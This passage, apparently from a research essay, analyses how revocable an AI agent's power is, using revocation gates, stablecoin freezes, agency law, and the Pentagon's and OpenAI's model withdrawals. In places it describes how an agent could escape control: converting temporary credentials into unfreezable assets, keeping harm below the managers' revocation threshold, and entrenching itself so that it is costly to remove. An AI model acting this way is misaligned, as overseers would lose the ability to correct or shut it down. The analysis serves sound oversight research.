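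In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro tested checks for withdrawn approval made shortly before a change to a support ticket. They caught approvals that the owner had already withdrawn but missed those withdrawn between the check and the change. To prevent this, the service has to check the approval and make the change in a single indivisible step.

Stopping work already under way is difficult when one system records approvals and another carries out the change. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a short-lived permit for one exact action. The approval system issues it, and the other system uses it up when it acts. A reservation can remain valid after a revocation until it expires, so one that lasts ten seconds adds about ten seconds to the delay in the worst case. Much shorter reservations are often practical. With 16 programs working on separate records, about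 95% of operations finished within 0.1 seconds, and nearly all within 0.3 seconds.

Such checks take little time. In 20 customer-service episodes, Khan's gate added about a millisecond to each write and never refused a legitimate write. The gate is also small enough that Khan could prove its main safety properties for a model of its core logic and test the real code against that model.

But the remedy works only if every action passes through the gate, a condition that security engineers call complete mediation. If a developer forgets to connect one tool to the gate, that tool's actions go ahead without anyone noticing. Khan reduces this risk by having the operating system block all network connections from the agent's tools except those to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time somebody uses it, instead of bypassing the gate. Actions that take effect through shared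 files or other programs on the same machine need further restrictions.

A company can impose such rules on its own computers but not on a supplier's. If the supplier's system accepts a request and never checks again, the answer is again "cannot tell" unless the supplier provides a way to block or inspect pending work. The check also enforces only the rules somebody has given it. It doesn't detect misbehaviour or initiate revocation, so it can raise q but not willingness to revoke, and it shortens only the last part of the delay. It can't reverse an action it has already released, such as a completed payment.

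### Estimating q for a real agent

None of these experiments measures how often revocation fails in a working company. Most of their results are close to all or nothing because they compare a system with the right check to one without it. This suggests q depends mainly on the route an action takes and how far it has progressed, and that an average over all of an agent's tools could be badly misleading.

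Suppose ten tools can reach the company's account. Revocation works with probability 0.999 for each of the nine that pass through a gate, and 0.5 for the one that doesn't. An agent that kept that last tool could do everything it wanted through it alone, so D for the account depends on the chance of closing all ten routes. That chance is just under 0.5, which puts D slightly above 0.5. Averaging the ten probabilities gives about 0.95, which would understate D as 0.05 if the delay were negligible.

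The delay model also treats revocation as either a complete success or a complete failure, while the scheduled payments fall in between. The company stopped all new spending but not the $4,000 already in the queue. It is more accurate to add such work separately. Let B be the value of everything that other services have accepted and will carry out without checking again. The expected exposure becomes:

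exposure = wq × min(L, ℓT + B) + (1 − wq) × L

Here q covers only whether the revocation stops new requests. The earlier example had a total limit of $50,000, an hourly limit of $500, a two-hour delay and a wq of 0.99. Without queued work, the exposure was $1,490. With $4,000 in the queue, the exposure is 0.99 × $5,000 + 0.01 × $50,000, or $5,450, and D rises from 0.03 to 0.11. The hourly limit does not prevent this increase, because each of the eight queued payments complies with it. A limit on how much work the agent may have pending at once would reduce B directly.

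To stop the queued payments, the company would have to ask the payment service to cancel them. It can find out in advance how often such requests succeed in time. Revoking an idle agent's access as a drill shows only that its token stops working. To learn about q and B, the company should revoke access while the agent has harmless test jobs queued, delegated and in progress, wait until the last would have run, and count how many took effect.

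## How durable owned assets and signed commitments are

Outsiders can sometimes disable an asset that an agent owns, even when the agent's own principal can't. An agent can also use a permission that lasts an hour to buy something that nobody can take back. A rule that discounts only what an agent borrows, and counts whatever it owns or has signed at full weight, can therefore misstate the agent's power.

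### Wallets that only the agent can open

A blockchain records how much money belongs to each address. Anyone who has the address's private key, a long secret number, can sign a transfer that the network will accept. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) calls this arrangement a poor fit for autonomous agents, because whoever holds the key has unilateral control of the money.

An agent has the only key if it generates the key itself and nobody else can read it. Whoever runs a computer can normally read its memory, but a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the processor, is meant to prevent this. According to *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), a survey of how agents sign transactions, a key stored there should resist extraction even if an attacker controls the machine's operating system. The hardware can also prove which code is running inside it, and *Secure Autonomous Agent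 Payments* (2025) suggests that a wallet could require this proof with each transaction. These designs are meant to keep out thieves, but they could also keep out the company that owns the machine if nobody has a backup of the key and the approved code cannot export it.

The company could still stop the spending by turning the machine off, a point *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) makes against firms that advertise wallets as making agents autonomous. A power score should reflect what the agent loses, so the wallet deserves a discount if its only key is on the company's hardware, even though the company can't recover the money. This reason for a discount doesn't apply if the agent can run elsewhere with a copy of the key.

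Companies can avoid the problem by never giving an agent such a wallet. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* recommends wallets with spending caps, time limits, lists of approved recipients and emergency revocation. The survey also describes a method that produces signatures without ever assembling the whole key in one place. If the company controls a part of the key that every signature needs, it can block any payment by withholding that part. Both kinds of wallet are borrowed access, so an assessor can treat them like the payment token.

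### Money that an issuer can freeze

The durability of a wallet also depends on the currency in it. USDT and USDC are stablecoins, digital tokens designed to stay worth one dollar each. Their issuers, Tether and Circle, can blacklist an address so that its tokens cannot move. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) compares this to a bank freezing an account. Bitcoin and ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, have no issuer that could freeze them.

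Stablecoin freezes have become common. *CeFi vs. DeFi* (2021) counted 449 blacklisted addresses for USDT and 8 for USDC. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found 2,418 for USDT and 341 for USDC on Ethereum by August 2025. *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide by the law firm EMM Legal, reports that Tether blacklisted 4,858 addresses in a recent twelve-month period, about 13 a day, and froze over $2.24 billion. Freezes usually last, since only 3.6% of blacklisted addresses have ever been removed from the list.

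But freezes often come too late. Wu and colleagues examined addresses that had held stablecoins and whose owners might have tried to evade a freeze. At least 7.3% of the USDT addresses and 18.7% of the USDC addresses were already empty when the freeze took effect. Tether needs several people to approve a freeze, and the first approval is visible on the blockchain. In 116 episodes, money left an address between that approval and the freeze, with a median delay of 5.3 hours. The typical delay across all freezes may be shorter, because these episodes include only owners who moved money in time.

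An issuer's freeze order is an ordinary transaction that competes with others for a place on the blockchain. In one case, Tether's freeze entered the queue 22 minutes before the owner's transfer, but the owner offered a higher fee. The transfer moved 100,000 USDT within 10 seconds, while the freeze waited for more than three hours.

A theft from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, shows that stolen cryptocurrency is harder to keep when an issuer can freeze it. The suspects are North Korean hackers, not an AI agent. On 29 October 2026 the thieves moved about $6.36 billion out of Binance's wallets, most of it in about 20 minutes (The Korea Times, *What to know about the $6.3 bil. hack on Binance*, 2026). Tether froze 971 million USDT 37 minutes after the main transfers, and Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later. No issuer could freeze the ether and bitcoin, which came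 to about $2.4 billion according to Novaknown. By 22 November the frozen total had reached $2.85 billion, but Binance had not confirmed how much it had recovered (Radar Digital, *Binance hack*, 2026).

An asset with no issuer can sometimes still be taken from whoever holds its key. Some of the stolen ether was on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, where a council of 12 people has emergency powers. With nine signatures, the council temporarily changed the network's software and moved 8,425 ether and 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens without the thieves' key, as Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026) explains. Brooks's *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (2026) values the assets at $30 million.

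For the purchasing agent's wallet, willingness to revoke and the reliability of revocation therefore depend on the issuer, and the company can only request a freeze. Tether and Circle reacted within an hour to the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, but a company can infer little from that about how they would treat a request to freeze $50,000. If the company thinks there is an even chance of a freeze within a day, D is about 0.5 for an agent that leaves its USDC where it is and close to 1 for an agent that can exchange it for ether first.

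### Suppliers who have not heard

An agent can also bind a company to new commitments after the company withdraws the agent's authority. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) summarises US common law on people who act for others. Revoking an agent's actual authority takes effect when the agent has notice of it, but does not by itself end the agent's apparent authority. Apparent authority is the power to bind the principal, here the company, to outsiders who reasonably believe, because of something the principal has done, that the agent may still act. Under section 3.11, it lasts until that belief is no longer reasonable.

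Suppose the company cancels the purchasing agent's authority at 10:55 but forgets to close its mailbox. At 14:00 the agent emails a $20,000 order to a supplier whose invoices the company has paid for a year. The supplier has no reason to suspect the cancellation, so under this rule the company is probably bound. The revocation delay for contracts lasts until each supplier knows of the cancellation. If the company notifies 39 of its 40 suppliers, the agent may still be able to bind it to the fortieth.

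An agent trying to gain power can't create apparent agency merely by assuring a new supplier that it has authority. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.6 Apparent Agency* states that apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". The company can create it by paying a few of the agent's invoices. The company may also be liable if it knows of a supplier's mistaken belief and fails to take reasonable steps to correct it, and the supplier justifiably acts on that belief to its detriment.

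Some powers survive an attempt to revoke them, even when everyone knows about the attempt. A power given as security, such as a lender's power to sell property if a loan goes unpaid, protects someone else's interest, so the person who granted it can't revoke it unless the parties have agreed otherwise. An agent with authority to arrange finance could give a lender such a power over the company's property, and the lender would keep that power after the company cancelled the agent's access.

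How these rules apply to AI is uncertain. The Restatement defines an agent as a person who consents to act for another, and software may not fit that definition. A court might treat the purchasing agent as the company's tool, as the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's shopping assistant, although that case concerned computer crime law, not contracts. This would probably not help the company, because the order would then look like the company's own message, and a supplier with no reason to doubt it would have a good argument for relying on it.

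A party may be able to leave even a binding contract by paying a fee. Suppose the company can leave the $50,000 supply contract for $10,000, and its managers would do so with probability 0.7. If the agent wants the goods delivered, the contract secures them with probability 0.3, so D is 0.3. The company loses the fee if it leaves, but the fee doesn't add to the agent's power.

Software can make a commitment harder to escape than a paper contract. *AESP* (2026) proposes agreements that two agents sign, so neither can change the terms alone, with the option of holding the payment in escrow on a blockchain. A company that regrets an ordinary contract can refuse to pay and argue about damages later, but with escrow the money may already have left its control. *AESP* limits this risk by sending a transaction to a person for approval if it fails any of eight checks, including a spending limit and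 a list of approved addresses.

### Payments, messages and disclosures

When an agent makes a payment, an assessor should subtract it from the agent's remaining budget and count whatever the agent got in return. Otherwise an agent that spent $50,000 of its revocable budget on ether would appear to have lost power.

Companies can sometimes reverse a completed payment. Basis Desk reports that Tether can destroy frozen tokens and issue replacements, that it has returned about $1.2 billion this way, and that Circle's software has no equivalent function. More often, a company can only compensate the victims. Binance set aside more than $6.34 billion of its own funds to cover the theft. This protects its customers but takes nothing from the thieves, so compensation should not reduce a power score, however much it reduces the harm.

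Nobody can make the recipient of a message forget it, but the company can sometimes make the contents useless. If an agent discloses a password, the company can change it, whereas a disclosed customer list stays useful until the customers change.

From the easiest to take away to the hardest, the cases run roughly as follows:

| Holding | Who can take it from the agent | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
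| Payment token | The company | Seconds to minutes once someone acts |
| Ether, with the only key in the company's own hardware | The company, by switching the hardware off | Minutes, but nobody can then use the money |
| USDT or USDC in the agent's wallet | The issuer | 37 to 40 minutes after the Binance theft, sometimes hours |
| Supply contract with an exit fee | The company, by paying | Depends on the terms |
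| Supply contract with no exit | Perhaps a court | Unpredictable |
| Ether, with a copy of the key elsewhere | Usually nobody | No time limit helps |
| Customer data sent to an outsider | Nobody | No time limit helps |

### Turning temporary access into something lasting

An agent can exchange assets higher in this table for ones lower down before anyone reacts. For example, it can use the payment token to buy USDC, exchange the USDC for ether, and keep the ether after the company cancels the token. The discount on the token should therefore depend on what the token can buy.

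Let c be the share of the token's limit that the agent can spend before revocation takes effect, and d the share of those purchases that the company can't take back. If revocation works, which has probability wq, the agent keeps cd. If it fails, the agent keeps everything. So:

D = wq × c × d + (1 − wq)

With a wq of 0.99, D is as follows, assuming that suppliers would take back four-fifths of any goods the agent bought:

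| Spending limit | Token can buy ether (d = 1) | Token can buy only returnable goods (d = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| None within the $50,000 total (c = 1) | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| $500 an hour, with a two-hour delay (c = 0.02) | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Restricting what the token can buy reduces D by about four-fifths, even if the agent can spend the full amount at once. The reduction is much smaller when a tight hourly limit is already in place. A purchase that gives the agent more access could also make c larger than 1. Kok Tin Gan, a security executive quoted in The Korea Times, thought a single signature might have given the Binance thieves unlimited, permanent access to an online wallet. A proxy that counts credentials would have counted that access as one credential.

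By 7 November the thieves had converted about $175 million of the stolen assets into roughly 2,300 bitcoin, which no issuer can freeze, according to EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026). Humans can sometimes block transfers of assets they can't freeze. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) describes how, during an attack on the trading system Balancer in November 2025, the board of the Gnosis bridge, which moves tokens between blockchains, temporarily halted outflows of several major tokens.

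Faster reactions are less useful if conversion happens long before anyone has a reason to act. Wu and colleagues found large transfers of USDT, worth about $1.73 billion, out of addresses that Tether froze within the following 88 days. About 90% of that money left more than 26 hours before the freeze, and only 1.5% left in the last four minutes. Some of this was probably ordinary spending by people who didn't expect a freeze. But an agent that plans ahead could convert its access in small, unremarkable steps while its behaviour still looks acceptable, before the revocation delay begins. A restriction on what the token can buy applies during that period too.

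### Measuring decisions that nobody reverses

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, propose a measure that seems to capture much of this. Their φ (phi) is the share of an AI system's decisions that it has authority to put into effect "without substantive external reversal". It ranges from 0, for an adviser whose every suggestion needs approval, to 1, for a system whose decisions all take effect with no real chance of reversal. They multiply φ by how often the system makes decisions, the average impact of each decision, and its reach, meaning the number of processes or places it affects. They call the product control mass, and in their model whoever has the most of it is in effective control.

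Shu and Wei also set three boundaries. AI systems should have a φ of 0 for decisions that would be very hard to reverse, no direct control of critical resources such as capital accounts or privileged credentials, and no ability to expand their own authority beyond a small, externally fixed rate without approval. Under the second boundary, the purchasing agent could not have its own wallet if the contents counted as critical. The third would apply to an agent that used one credential to create others. Shu and Wei present a theorem that these boundaries keep humans in control, but in the proof they argue only that the AI's control mass has some upper limit in the restricted areas. They don't show that the limit on its total control mass is lower than the humans' control mass.

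Because the formula multiplies averages, it understates an agent's control mass when the irreversible decisions are also the large ones. Suppose that an agent makes 990 draft orders a day that staff can delete, each with an impact of $10, and 10 irreversible payments of $5,000. Its φ is 0.01, because 10 of its 1,000 decisions are irreversible. With a reach of 1, its control mass is the total impact of $59,900 multiplied by 0.01, or $599, but the irreversible payments alone total $50,000. Weighting φ by impact would fix this, and would also stop an agent from lowering its φ by producing more drafts.

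Shu and Wei acknowledge that their model is uncalibrated. To measure φ for software operations, they suggest using the fraction of deployments, repairs and credential changes that AI tools initiate, and how often humans override them. A company could get both from its logs. But a low override rate might mean that the decisions were good, that reviewers approved them without looking, or that it was already too late to intervene. Humans could have reversed a bad decision only in the first case.

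A test with deliberate errors would separate these cases better. If a company planted 100 bad orders among the agent's real ones, and staff stopped 90 in time, φ for orders of that kind would be about 0.10. Like D, the result would depend on noticing, willingness and reliability. Such tests are practical for small orders with cooperative suppliers, but much harder for large payments and data disclosures, where a planted error that nobody stopped would do real damage. Because φ is a share of the decisions an agent makes, a payment right it has never used does not affect φ.

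## What withdrawing an AI system costs its users

A company that can cancel its purchasing agent's token in seconds may still leave it active after discovering unwanted orders, because cancelling it would also stop deliveries the company needs. This reluctance lowers w, the willingness to revoke, whose value has so far been assumed. An assessor can estimate w by comparing what the company would lose by revoking access with the harm it would prevent.

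### Power that comes from being needed

The sociologist Richard Emerson treated power as a feature of a relationship between two parties. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argues that it means little to call someone powerful without adding over whom. In this theory, how much one party depends on another is determined by two things:

- how much it wants what the other provides, which increases its dependence;
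- how easily it could get the same thing elsewhere, which reduces its dependence. The costs of the alternatives have to be included.

Emerson claims only that dependence rises with need and falls with the availability of alternatives, and leaves the exact formula to empirical research. A home builder, for example, depends heavily on a lender if the builder badly needs capital and no other lender will supply it.

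The lender's power over the builder then equals the builder's dependence on the lender. Emerson defines this power as the amount of resistance from the builder the lender could overcome. It exists even if the lender never uses it, and nobody can observe it until the lender demands something the builder doesn't want to give.

Emerson wrote about people and groups, but his account of dependence applies fairly easily to software. A company's needs and alternatives determine how much it depends on its purchasing agent, so an assessor does not have to assume that the agent wants anything. A power proxy does not measure this dependence.

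A company and its agent can also depend on each other. The purchasing agent relies on the company for its token and the computers it runs on. Emerson argues that equal power on both sides doesn't cancel out, and each party may still have a great deal of control over the other. So even though the company can switch the agent off, it could lose a lot by doing so.

Emerson distinguishes two ways the weaker party may respond. It can change its own standards so that compliance is less painful, which leaves the relationship as unequal as before. A company does this when it comes to regard overpriced orders as a normal business expense, and its w falls because its managers no longer see a problem to act on. The weaker party can also change the relationship itself, by wanting less from the stronger party or by finding another source.

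In the theory, the weaker party can also restore the balance by making the stronger one more dependent on it. A company could do this by ensuring that its agent has no other source of computing power or money. Switching the agent off would then be more effective, but the company's deliveries would depend on the agent as much as before, so the managers may be just as reluctant to do it.

### The decision rule behind w

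Both of Emerson's variables have rough equivalents in money. Let C be the revocation cost:

C = (daily loss without the agent × days until a replacement works) + cost of the replacement

Suppose the company loses $150,000 for every day without purchases and needs 12 days and $200,000 to get a replacement working. Then C is $2 million. If the company kept a few trained buyers who could take over in half a day for $25,000, C would be $100,000. The company needs its supplies just as much in both cases, but it has a better alternative in the second.

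Let H be the harm the company expects from now on if it leaves the agent's access in place. Revocation prevents this harm only if it works, which has probability q, while the company pays C either way. A company that weighs costs against benefits will revoke access when:

q × H > C

With q at 0.99 and C at $2 million, H has to exceed about $2.02 million. A company that expects less harm than this will leave the agent's access in place, even if it is certain the agent is misbehaving. In Emerson's terms, the agent could overcome about $2 million worth of the company's resistance.

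Managers are rarely certain that an agent is causing harm, which makes them less likely to withdraw it. Suppose an odd pattern of orders would cost the company $5 million if it were deliberate and nothing otherwise. If the managers think there is a 30% chance that it is deliberate, the expected harm H is $1.5 million and they do nothing. They would act only if that chance exceeded about 40%. If C, the cost of withdrawing the agent, were $100,000, they would act at about 2%. A company that can replace its agent cheaply can therefore act on weak evidence, which is often all that is available early on.

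To calculate w from this rule, the company could list ways the agent might misbehave and estimate the harm from each. Suppose it lists ten, all equally likely, with expected harms of $10,000, $20,000, $50,000, $200,000, $500,000, $1 million, $1.5 million, $3 million, $5 million and $10 million. The table gives w for three revocation costs, and the resulting D when the delay is one hour, q is 0.99 and r is 0.01 per day.

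| Revocation cost | Cases in which the company revokes | w | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 3 of 10 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| $100,000 | 7 of 10 | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| $5,000 | 10 of 10 | 1 | 0.01 |

The agent's holdings and the company's tools for revoking them are the same in every row.

The first row's D of 0.70 averages two very different situations. In the three most harmful cases, the company cuts the agent off within an hour and D is 0.01. In the other seven, it does nothing and D is 1. An agent that could predict the threshold would keep the harm it causes below $2 million and never lose its access. For such an agent, the assessor should count the holding in full for every goal the agent can achieve below the threshold.

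The result also depends on how far ahead the managers look. If keeping the agent costs the company $1.5 million a year and removing it would cost $2 million once, managers who consider only the next year will keep it every year. After five years the company will have lost $7.5 million. Managers who looked three years ahead would expect to lose $4.5 million by keeping the agent and would remove it at once.

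If cancelling the token costs more than the agent could spend with it, as in the earlier $60,000 example, lowering the token's spending limit makes the company even less willing to cancel it. The token should then count at its full value, although the lower limit reduces that value.

Real decisions will depart from this rule. A manager who would be blamed for halted deliveries, but not for slightly inflated prices, has a much higher threshold for withdrawing the agent than the company does. The company may also ignore harm to outsiders. If the agent's conduct costs customers $10 million and the company $1 million, a company that considers only its own losses will not pay $2 million to stop it.

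### Paying for a slower withdrawal

Besides cutting the agent off today or keeping it indefinitely, the company can phase it out through a planned handover. Suppose the misbehaviour costs $10,000 a day, immediate removal costs $2 million, and a 30-day handover costs $300,000. Harm during the handover adds another $300,000, for a total of $600,000. Keeping the agent for a year costs $3.65 million. The handover is the cheapest option unless the harm exceeds about $57,000 a day, above which immediate removal is cheaper.

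The company in this example is fully willing to revoke access, so w is 1. The difficulty of removing the agent affects T instead, because the agent keeps its access for 30 days after the managers decide to end it. D is then about 0.27, compared with 0.01 if they had acted within the hour. An assessor who asked only whether the company would ever remove a misbehaving agent would get the score badly wrong.

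Withdrawing only part of an agent's access may cost even less. If the suspicious orders all go to one supplier, blocking payments to that supplier might cost the company a few thousand dollars. The rule applies to each option separately, so w can be close to 1 for a narrow restriction and close to 0 for removing the agent.

### Keeping the right but losing the alternative

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) discuss the same problem for whole institutions in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* The paper examines how AI could contribute to human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control, and which safeguards would have to fail. One safeguard is switching the system off, which they accept is often practical and effective. But if finance, medicine or logistics relies on the system, the people in charge may be under strong pressure to keep it running.

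An organisation in this position may keep its legal authority over the system and its physical access to the machines but lack a workable alternative. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a "nominal right" to withdraw the delegation is not enough, and that what matters is whether the organisation could reverse it in practice. As people lose the knowledge and resources to do the work themselves, the organisation can keep this right but find it steadily harder to use. They don't regard this as inevitable, since independent fallback systems, staff who keep their expertise and tested exit plans can all make an interruption less disruptive.

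They also list six factors that affect whether humans can intervene. The first four are whether humans can locate the process, observe what it does, isolate it, and find someone with the authority to act. The other two are how much depends on the system and how much independent fallback capacity exists. They give no formula for combining them. In the delay model, the first four mostly affect T and q, while dependence and fallback capacity affect C and, through it, w.

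The condition that a fallback must be independent of the failure is important. A second purchasing agent built on the same model could take over within minutes, so it would reduce C to almost nothing. But if the model caused the first agent's misbehaviour, the replacement might do the same. The company would be more willing to revoke the first agent's access but would gain little by doing so. Fallback capacity therefore has to be judged against a particular fault. The same second agent would be a good fallback, for example, if someone had stolen the first one's credentials.

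Sienicki and Sienicki's analysis is conceptual and has no data on how often organisations cannot do without a system. Two withdrawals of AI models in 2025 and 2026 show some of what removal can involve.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In November 2024 Anthropic agreed with Palantir, a data-analysis company, and Amazon's cloud business to bring its model Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies, according to Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Claude became part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse intelligence. For a long time Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified work.

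After the raid in January 2026 that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used its AI. Anthropic called the question routine. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, began to worry about what would happen if the software failed or refused a request during the next such operation. Michael took this concern to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and by his account the department's leaders realised how dependent they were on one supplier, with no alternative.

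The Pentagon and Anthropic were already negotiating Claude's terms of use. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In mid-February, a senior official told reporters that the department might end the relationship but would need "an orderly replacement" (Axios, *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

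On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, allowing six months to move the work to another provider (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud*, 2026). Some accounts date the designation to March because the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic on 5 March (Michigan Public, *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

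The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth's announcement. The military kept using Claude in the war, even after the Pentagon officially labelled Anthropic a national security risk, because it had no replacement ready. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that in mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations to other models.

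Scientific American explains that technicians have to remove each Claude integration separately, and that any replacement must pass strict security reviews before it can be used on a classified system. Even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon can take months. Operators who had spent months learning how Claude tends to fail would have to learn how a new model fails.

On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that, whatever the merits of the dispute, it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model", because the leading model can change from month to month. The department had by then added models from several other companies, which is Emerson's remedy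 of finding another source.

The BBC reported on 5 October, citing an official, that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The Dominican news site Acento carries the report in Spanish as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*. Several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the Pentagon had still been using Claude the week before for research, analysis and intelligence gathering. The department had missed its end-of-August target for the removal, and the BBC could not establish why.

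Accounts of the Maven system conflict. Michael said on 10 September that all of the Maven work had moved "months ago", but Genbeta, retelling the BBC's report, says Claude was still inside Maven more than a month after the August deadline. The use that the BBC's sources described could belong to the 10% that Michael said was unfinished, but that would not explain Claude's reported presence in Maven. The value of D for Claude's role there depends on when the work moved. With r at 0.01 per day, D would be 0.70 if the work moved in late June, about 120 days after the announcement, and 0.89 if it moved in early October, after about 220 days. Both figures assume that the withdrawal was certain to succeed, and both measure the delay from the decision.

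Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television on 11 October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, adds that users can now choose among models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Sankar may be right, but Palantir has a stake in the claim, since it supplies the Maven system and he also said that the ability to switch models was driving its commercial growth. Even if operations did not suffer, the replacement followed seven months of preparation, so his statement is weak evidence of what removing Claude overnight in March would have done.

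All of this arose from a contract dispute with a vendor, not from misconduct by an AI agent. Michael feared that the software might fail or refuse a request during an operation, or that a rogue developer might sabotage the model, but these fears were about what could happen, not about anything Claude had done. A federal appeals court in Washington relied on the company's refusal to permit certain uses when it upheld the designation on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A judge in California had ruled against the blacklisting in a separate case a month earlier, but that ruling left the department free to stop using Claude and choose another provider, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026). The department had the right to withdraw throughout, so the law does not explain why the withdrawal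 took seven months.

### GPT-4o and the users who wanted it back

The Pentagon was both the user and the party that decided to stop, but when a company withdraws a consumer model, most of the burden falls on its users. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying customers could keep GPT-4o. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman also promised to watch how many people used the model when deciding when to retire it.

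OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Critics had earlier called a version of the model agreeable to the point of being almost sycophantic, but that trait was apparently also one reason the model was hard to withdraw.

OpenAI had complete technical control over GPT-4o and succeeded in withdrawing it, but the withdrawal didn't last. The delay model leaves out this possibility because it assumes that access never resumes once it stops. Suppose a company cuts an agent off immediately, restores its access after five days because of complaints, and never tries again. With r at 0.01 per day, the agent loses only about 5% of the value of its access, so D is 0.95. An assessor who recorded the episode as a successful revocation would set D at zero.

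Six months later OpenAI tried again, announcing on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then only 0.1% of users chose the model each day, and most had moved to GPT-5.2. OpenAI had also used the earlier complaints to give its newer models more personality and let users adjust their warmth. In Emerson's terms, it had improved the alternatives, and as people switched to them, users stood to lose less in total from the removal.

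Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated that 0.1% of users could still mean about 100,000 people, and a psychologist quoted in the article compared their loss to that of a close relationship. Those who remained were probably the people for whom the newer models were the poorest substitute. They were too few to change the decision, whereas the protests in August had changed it within days. The share of users who rely on a system can therefore be a good predictor of what its owner will do, even when it is a poor measure of how much removing the system would harm any one of them.

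The second withdrawal was also only partial. At that time, OpenAI still offered GPT-4o through its API, the interface that lets other software use its models, and some users were building their own versions of the chatbot with it. Keeping the API available probably made the withdrawal an easier decision.

### Applying the two cases to a misbehaving agent

Both cases are reasonable evidence that C can be large and that it can fall. The Pentagon and OpenAI each had the right and the technical means to withdraw a model, but each needed months to withdraw it permanently. Removal became easier once other models could do the same work, roughly as Emerson's theory predicts.

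The slow withdrawals are much weaker evidence about w, which concerns what people do after they notice an agent misbehaving. Neither organisation was weighing the disruption of removal against harm from an agent's actions. If Claude had been falsifying intelligence, the Pentagon might have accepted serious disruption and cut it off within hours. So these cases could make people look more reluctant to withdraw an agent than they would be in an emergency.

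Reported cases are also biased in the opposite direction. Both cases became news because somebody decided to withdraw a model. If an organisation notices a problem but keeps the model because removing it would cost too much, outsiders will probably never hear about it. In such cases w is effectively zero, and a collection of reported withdrawals will include almost none of them.

The available replacements also differed. The Pentagon could move Claude's work to models from other companies, which made sense because it objected to one vendor's terms. If an agent had misbehaved, its users would first have to find out whether the other available models had the same flaw. If they did, or if nobody could tell, those models would not be suitable replacements, and C would include the cost of returning the work to people.

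Neither model is known to have done anything to make itself harder to remove. The Pentagon's dependence came from its own purchasing decisions and from Anthropic's engineers, and GPT-4o's popularity came from how OpenAI had trained it. An agent that works inside an organisation for years might add to such dependence through its ordinary work, or on purpose. A value of w based on these cases is therefore at best a starting point. An assessor needs to adjust it for how much the particular agent's users would lose if it were removed today, and for which kinds of misconduct they would consider serious enough to justify that loss.

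## How an agent can become harder to remove without holding more

Suppose the purchasing agent has been running for two years. At the start, managers who noticed a problem would have cut it off 95% of the time, but now they would do so only half the time. With q at 0.99, a one-hour delay and r at 0.01 per day, this fall in w raises D from about 0.06 to about 0.5. If the agent's holdings have a face value of $100,000, their discounted weight rises from about $6,000 to about $50,500, even though the agent has gained no credential, budget or tool. At the old w, it would have needed more than eight times the holdings to reach that figure. A company that recalculated D only when the agent's access changed would miss the increase.

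### How managers make themselves costly to replace

Economists have studied this kind of entrenchment in people. *Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) models managers who spend a company's money on things that are worth more under their own management than under anyone else's. Dismissing such a manager then reduces the value of what the company bought. A secretary likewise has a reason to design a filing system that nobody else can follow.

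Their main example is a railway whose chief executive can either pay spare cash to the shareholders or use it to upgrade the line. Suppose the upgrade costs $10 million. It makes the railway worth $9 million more under the current chief executive, but only $6 million more under the best available replacement. The shareholders lose $1 million. But the board can't get the $10 million back, so when it next considers a dismissal, it compares only what the railway would be worth under each person. The upgrade has shifted that comparison by $3 million in the current chief executive's favor.

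In the model, the manager chooses the investment that maximises:

θ × V + (1 − θ) × f(G)

- θ (theta) is the share of the company that the manager owns.
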